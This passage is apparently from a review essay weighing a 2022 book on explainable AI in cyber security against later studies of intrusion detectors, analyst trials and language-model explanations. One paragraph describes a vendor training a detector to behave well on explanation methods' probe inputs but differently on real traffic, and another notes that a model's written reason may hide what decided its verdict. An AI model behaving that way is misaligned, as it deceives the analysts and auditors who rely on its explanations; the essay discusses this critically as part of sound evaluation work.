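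Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest did this. It relied mainly on two features to separate fragments from ordinary flows, including the SYN flag count (the number of connection-opening packets). To tell one attack's fragments from another's, it used four other features, including the initial window size (how much data a computer will accept at once). Islam and colleagues tag the SYN count with C and the window size with all three letters. An explanation could therefore correctly attribute an alert to the SYN count and still mislead the analyst by calling the alert a threat to confidentiality.

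The faults also affect the unseen-attack results. The Hulk attack, which supplies 41% of the attacks in Islam and colleagues' test set, didn't work as a denial of service because the tool set each connection to close instead of staying open. Correction reduced the number of SQL injection flows from 21 to 12, and Engelen and colleagues' random forest missed all three in its test set. Yet the forest's overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after correction. The chapter's headline scores might therefore be similar on corrected data, but such scores show very little about how well a model detects rare attacks.

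Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many more errors and released a fully rebuilt version of the dataset. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), the patched software still lacks the standard rule for cutting off long-running flows, so its records differ from what network equipment would produce.

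A recent experiment shows how much harder unseen attacks can be to detect. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used Liu and colleagues' version of the dataset, removed duplicates and withheld whole families of attacks from training. When Hulk was withheld, for example, so were the other denial-of-service tools, though DDoS attacks remained. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a random forest caught 76.2% of the unseen attacks on average, XGBoost 40.2%, and two neural networks 25.8% and 22.8%. All four had caught at least 99.9% of known attacks.

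For port scans, the forest averaged 48%, ranging from 23% to 85% depending on which records were in the sample. Islam and colleagues reported 99.90% for the same attack, with a forest that raised far fewer false alarms. Zaro didn't use CIA tags, so the tagged features might still help on the corrected data, but testing this would require a new experiment.

### The same idea at Edinburgh Napier

Kalutharage, Liu and Chrysoulas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic learning and domain knowledge-driven explainable AI*, developed the CIA tags further. Their table of attacks and principles matches Islam and colleagues' table entry for entry, but their reference list doesn't include the earlier papers.

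Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless traffic. A large reconstruction error marks a flow as unusual. SHAP then picks out the most influential features, and the system compares their values with thresholds stored in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts and rules. If a value is over its threshold, the system treats the flow as an attack and looks up the CIA principle at risk. Finally, an OpenAI GPT model receives the feature values and matching entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and writes an explanation with advice on how to respond. This addition is useful because "availability" alone wouldn't tell an analyst what to do next.

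Kalutharage and colleagues also have better evidence that human knowledge can help. On a home network with eight smart devices, accuracy rose from 0.91 with thresholds taken from data to 0.97 after security experts adjusted them. But the experts had watched that network's traffic before adjusting the thresholds, and the second test used the same dataset, so part of the gain may not carry over to another home.

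The CIA labels remain largely untested. Kalutharage and colleagues give no accuracy figure for them, and the attacks they describe running were all denial of service, so a system that always output "availability" would have been right. They report 100% accuracy for the MITRE ATT&CK matches, based on a manual check that they illustrate with two examples, but they don't say how many alerts they checked.

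## How do the book's claims stand against later research?

The 2022 volume came out just as researchers were starting to publish general surveys of XAI in cyber security. A few months later, Zhang, Al Hamadi and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* that no survey article yet concentrated on the subject. They had overlooked at least one, *XAI for Cybersecurity* by Srivastava, Jhaveri and colleagues (2022), a 33-page survey dated June 2022. Ahmed's volume, on sale since April, also had a 28-page overview in chapter 2.

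### Surveys and rival books

Zhang and colleagues searched nine databases and search engines for work published in English from 2011 to 2022, screened the titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, included only peer-reviewed work and then followed up the reference lists. Because both surveys describe how they selected papers, readers can judge what each is likely to have missed. An edited book has no such procedure, which may be why one on explainability includes a chapter about hiding a phone's location. However, a chapter can describe a new method at length, as chapter 4 does. Book chapters are rare in this field, making up 2.8% of the publications that Rjoub and colleagues counted.

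Zhang and colleagues also devote part of their survey to attacks on XAI itself, a subject that none of the volume's chapter titles mentions.

In their survey, Srivastava and colleagues write that XAI could completely eliminate biases in datasets, a claim as bold as any in the volume's abstract. Rjoub and colleagues are more cautious in theirs, warning that the field has a long way to go before security teams widely use XAI.

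Two later books cover similar ground. Sarker's *AI-driven cybersecurity and threat intelligence* covers explainability alongside automation and decision-making in 200 pages. A book with a single author can keep to one argument and one set of terms more easily than a book of twelve separate chapters. Ahmad, Srivastava and Ullah's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Next Generation Cybersecurity* is the closer match. Its aims include protecting privacy and reducing computing and communication overhead, and the word "explainability" or a related term appears in the titles of its first three chapters.

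No scholarly review of the 2022 volume seems to be available, nor is a citation count for the whole book readily available. The pages that mention it are mostly from library catalogues and bookshops. Adelaide University lists a total of 32 Scopus citations for the two chapters Ahmed co-wrote, and 147 for his 2024 review of AI for malware detection. Khalifa University lists 295 for Zhang and colleagues' survey. Researchers tend to cite journal surveys more than book chapters, so the gap is better evidence of reach than of quality.

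### Do explanations help analysts?

Since the volume appeared, other researchers have asked analysts what they want from an explanation, and a few have measured how explanations affect the analysts' work.

For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres, which handle an organisation's alerts, and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted to see the evidence and the next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions during live work. They also wanted to know how one alert related to others, since a phishing email and a later change in someone's access rights may belong to the same attack.

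One of the paper's examples is a failed login under the name "admin". SHAP would give high scores to the words "invalid user", to the name and to the sender's address. Rastogi and colleagues would instead tell the analyst that the same address has tried several machines, that "admin" isn't a valid user on this one, and that the pattern matches a known campaign. Most of that information comes from outside the model. The CIA tags in chapter 4 help somewhat, because "threat to confidentiality" is a security concept, but they don't supply this context.

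Interviews can't show whether explanations improve decisions. Rastogi and colleagues do report that a tailored interface cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but they don't say how many analysts took part, and the comparison group also had basic explanations. They also found that participants would accept a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported, which is worrying because their job is to catch attacks.

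In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) measured decisions directly. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. An AI system made a recommendation for each alert, and each participant saw four alerts with each style of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Changed their first answer |
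|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

This is good news for the volume's contributors. Nobody worked without any explanation, but a confidence display is close to the bare score of 0.97 on the company laptop. Adding optional reasons raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and added less than a second per alert. However, each style was tested on only 96 decisions, so the gap amounts to about 16 decisions. An alert that takes 20 seconds is also much simpler than one that takes twelve minutes. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the results preliminary.

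Trust also rose, from 54 to 78 on a 100-point scale. Rajhans calls this "trust calibration", meaning that people trust the AI about as much as it deserves. But the scale measures only how much they trusted it, and the paper gives no figure for how often the AI was right. The novices tended to trust the written reasons too much.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant designed to avoid over-reliance by withholding the verdict. It suggests which parts of an alert's data to examine and uses SHAP to present evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people with no experience as analysts were 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster with its help. They received the suggestions and the SHAP evidence together, so the gain could be due to either.

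The largest trial is by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing a Microsoft product, an AI agent that judges emails reported by staff. He randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

- 52 worked without the agent, on emails in random order.
- 59 had the emails that the agent considered malicious at the front of the queue, but didn't know that AI had sorted them.
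- 56 had the same order and also saw the agent's verdict with a short written reason.

Bono then calculated that analysts who checked only the emails the agent flagged would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 77% higher. Those figures assume the agent makes no mistakes. If its precision and recall were 80%, the F1 gain would fall to 48%.

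Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to the agent's sorting of the queue and 17% to its verdicts and reasons together, so an agent that sorted the queue without giving verdicts or explanations would have delivered most of the benefit.

Each queue also contained one malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. Of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict and reason, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed that email, compared with 17% (9 of 52) of those working alone. Analysts were more careful when the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, and the difference between the groups in that case was small enough to be chance.

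Bono concludes that people needn't check the emails the agent clears, because they will probably agree with it anyway. Skipping this check would save a lot of time, but it would also let through malicious emails that people can catch. The unaided analysts caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people using an AI tool to sort alerts in a simulated operations centre. Participants accepted confident wording more readily than cautious wording, even when the alerts were no better. Those who met an error early kept overruling the system after it had improved. Malamas and Koutras don't give the number of participants when they describe them, so it is hard to know how general these patterns are.

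The contributors' claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Explanations can improve decisions, depending on their format, but they may not save effort. Singh and Mulgund conclude in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* that explanations shift analysts' mental work without removing it, because someone has to assess the explanation as well as the alert.

### Do explanations match expert knowledge, or each other?

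Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, compare SHAP's explanations with what experts would expect. For each type of attack, they draw up a list of relevant features from MITRE ATT&CK and its companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND. They then take the k features that SHAP ranks highest for an alert and calculate

alignment precision = (top k features on the expert list) ÷ k.

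If two of the top five features are on the expert list, the score is 0.4. A second measure, alignment recall, is the share of the expert list that appears among the top k features.

They tested three detectors on CICIDS2017, the dataset that Islam and colleagues also used. With five features per explanation, average precision was 0.30 for a deep neural network, 0.17 for a network that combines two other designs, and 0.09 for a random forest. An analyst reading the random forest's top five features would therefore find an expected one in fewer than half of the explanations. The random forest may have done little better than chance, since five features picked at random from the dataset's 78 would score about 0.13 for denial of service, which has ten expected features.

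A low score may mean that SHAP misreported what the forest used, or that SHAP is right and the forest relies on features no expert would choose. The expert lists may also be wrong. The lists for botnets and infiltration were empty, so every detector scored zero on those attacks, which lowered the averages. Alquliti and colleagues acknowledge that the lists need more work. Their scores measure agreement with experts rather than faithfulness, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad detector should score badly.

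Another possible check is whether two methods agree. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies both LIME and SHAP to a random forest with 95.3% accuracy on UNSW-NB15, another public dataset of network traffic. Both methods pointed to the amount of data sent in each direction and the length of the connection. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on altered inputs, so they can share a mistake, for example if the changes create traffic that could never occur. The paper is also unclear about whether it tested stability, meaning that an explanation stays much the same when the input barely changes. The introduction lists stability among the things evaluated, but the abstract leaves it to future research.

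People can also manipulate explanations. Chapter 4 warns about a vendor who picks whichever explanation customers like. A vendor could go further and train a model to behave well on the artificial inputs that an explanation method uses but differently on real traffic. The explanation would then look harmless even to a careful analyst.

### Finding faults in the detector

The case for XAI is strongest when engineers use it, because they don't have to decide in 20 seconds. Engelen and colleagues' random forest had an accuracy of 0.99 on CICIDS2017. They had to examine the features it relied on to discover that it was recognising fragments left by faulty software. An engineer who found the same problem in a company's detector could repair the data before an attacker benefited.

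Rjoub and colleagues write that models able to explain their decisions can reduce false alarms. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* more carefully attributes any reduction to what people do after reading the explanations, such as changing the alert threshold.

Explanations are also useful as records. Senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they wanted to trace an explanation back to the model version that produced it and the data behind that model. Rajhans suggests logging which explanations an analyst opened before dismissing an alert. If a suspended employee later challenges the decision, the log would show what the analyst knew at the time.

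*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) adds that a security team needs to know how an intruder got in so that it can block that route. That's true, but SHAP gives a different kind of explanation. It can show that the number of bytes sent raised the laptop's score, but not that the intruder used a stolen password, unless the model had data about the login.

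### Have explainable models replaced black boxes?

Ahmed and colleagues predicted that XAI would replace black-box algorithms, but so far it hasn't. The detectors in these later studies are mostly neural networks and combinations of decision trees, with SHAP or LIME added afterwards. Even adding explanations this way is far from routine. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists the remaining obstacles as poor integration with analysts' tools, explanations that don't correspond to security concepts, and extra computing time during live investigations.

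The Transformer detectors that Ahmed published in 2025 are black boxes too. To recognise new ransomware, Gaber, Ahmed and Janicke (2025), in *Zero day ransomware detection with pulse*, first run each program under Peekaboo, a tool that records the instructions the processor carries out, even if the malware tries to hide its behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *Zero Day Ransomware Detection with Pulse* (2024), explains that these instructions follow Zipf's law, meaning that the most common one appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. Words in human languages follow a similar pattern, and Transformers are good at language.

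The test is stricter than many because Gaber and colleagues removed any functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that appeared in both the training and the test samples, so the model could not succeed by recognising code it had seen in training. According to the abstract, the model identified the new samples with high accuracy. Gaber, Ahmed and Janicke (2025) extended the approach to malware in general with a detector called Alpha.

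Neither abstract mentions explaining a verdict. Pulse classifies individual functions, so it could perhaps show an engineer which part of a program looked malicious, but not why it looked that way.

These results are hard to reconcile with Ahmed and colleagues' statement that traditional AI algorithms will not be able to address zero-day attacks. *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) summarises another study, in which a simple neural network detected 92.45% of unseen network attacks on average. However, a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Zaro's neural networks detected only about a quarter of unseen attacks when he limited false alarms to 1%. Most of these tests also use known attacks that the researchers left out of training, and these may be easier to detect than real zero-day attacks.

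So black-box detectors can catch some new attacks and miss many others. Detection seems to depend on the data, the features and how closely the new attack resembles an old one. None of these studies shows that adding an explanation raises the detection rate.

Defenders can also use language models to look for flaws in their own software and fix them before anyone exploits them. Explanations matter less here, because a developer can test a reported flaw by trying to trigger it. If the program crashes, the flaw is real, even if the model's explanation of how it found the flaw is wrong.

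### Reasons in words

In 2022, analysts usually got a list of features as the explanation for an alert. A language model can now turn that list into sentences. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a system by Kaneko and colleagues in which a language model uses extra information about the network to explain low-level events. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and more useful than those of a baseline model.

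Using a language model to put feature scores into words addresses the complaint that they are hard to read, but the language model can add errors of its own. If SHAP attributes most of the laptop's score to the bytes sent out, the language model might write that the laptop was "sending payroll files to an unknown server", although the detector's data included no file names.

The problem remains when the language model makes the decision itself. Its written reason is also output, and may leave out what decided the verdict. Bono's trial gives some idea of how analysts respond to such reasons. To create the wrongly cleared emails, he took malicious messages and attached generic reasons suited to harmless ones. For instance, a fake message from Microsoft 365 got the reason that the agent had given for a genuine one. The reason therefore had nothing to do with how the agent had judged the malicious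 email, yet nearly half of the analysts accepted the verdict. Bono always showed the verdict and the reason together, so the verdict alone may have persuaded them.

An engineer can test a written reason in much the same way as a list of features. If the agent clears an email and gives the reason "the sender is a regular supplier", she can replace the sender with a stranger and run the agent on the email again. If the verdict doesn't change, the sender probably wasn't the deciding factor.
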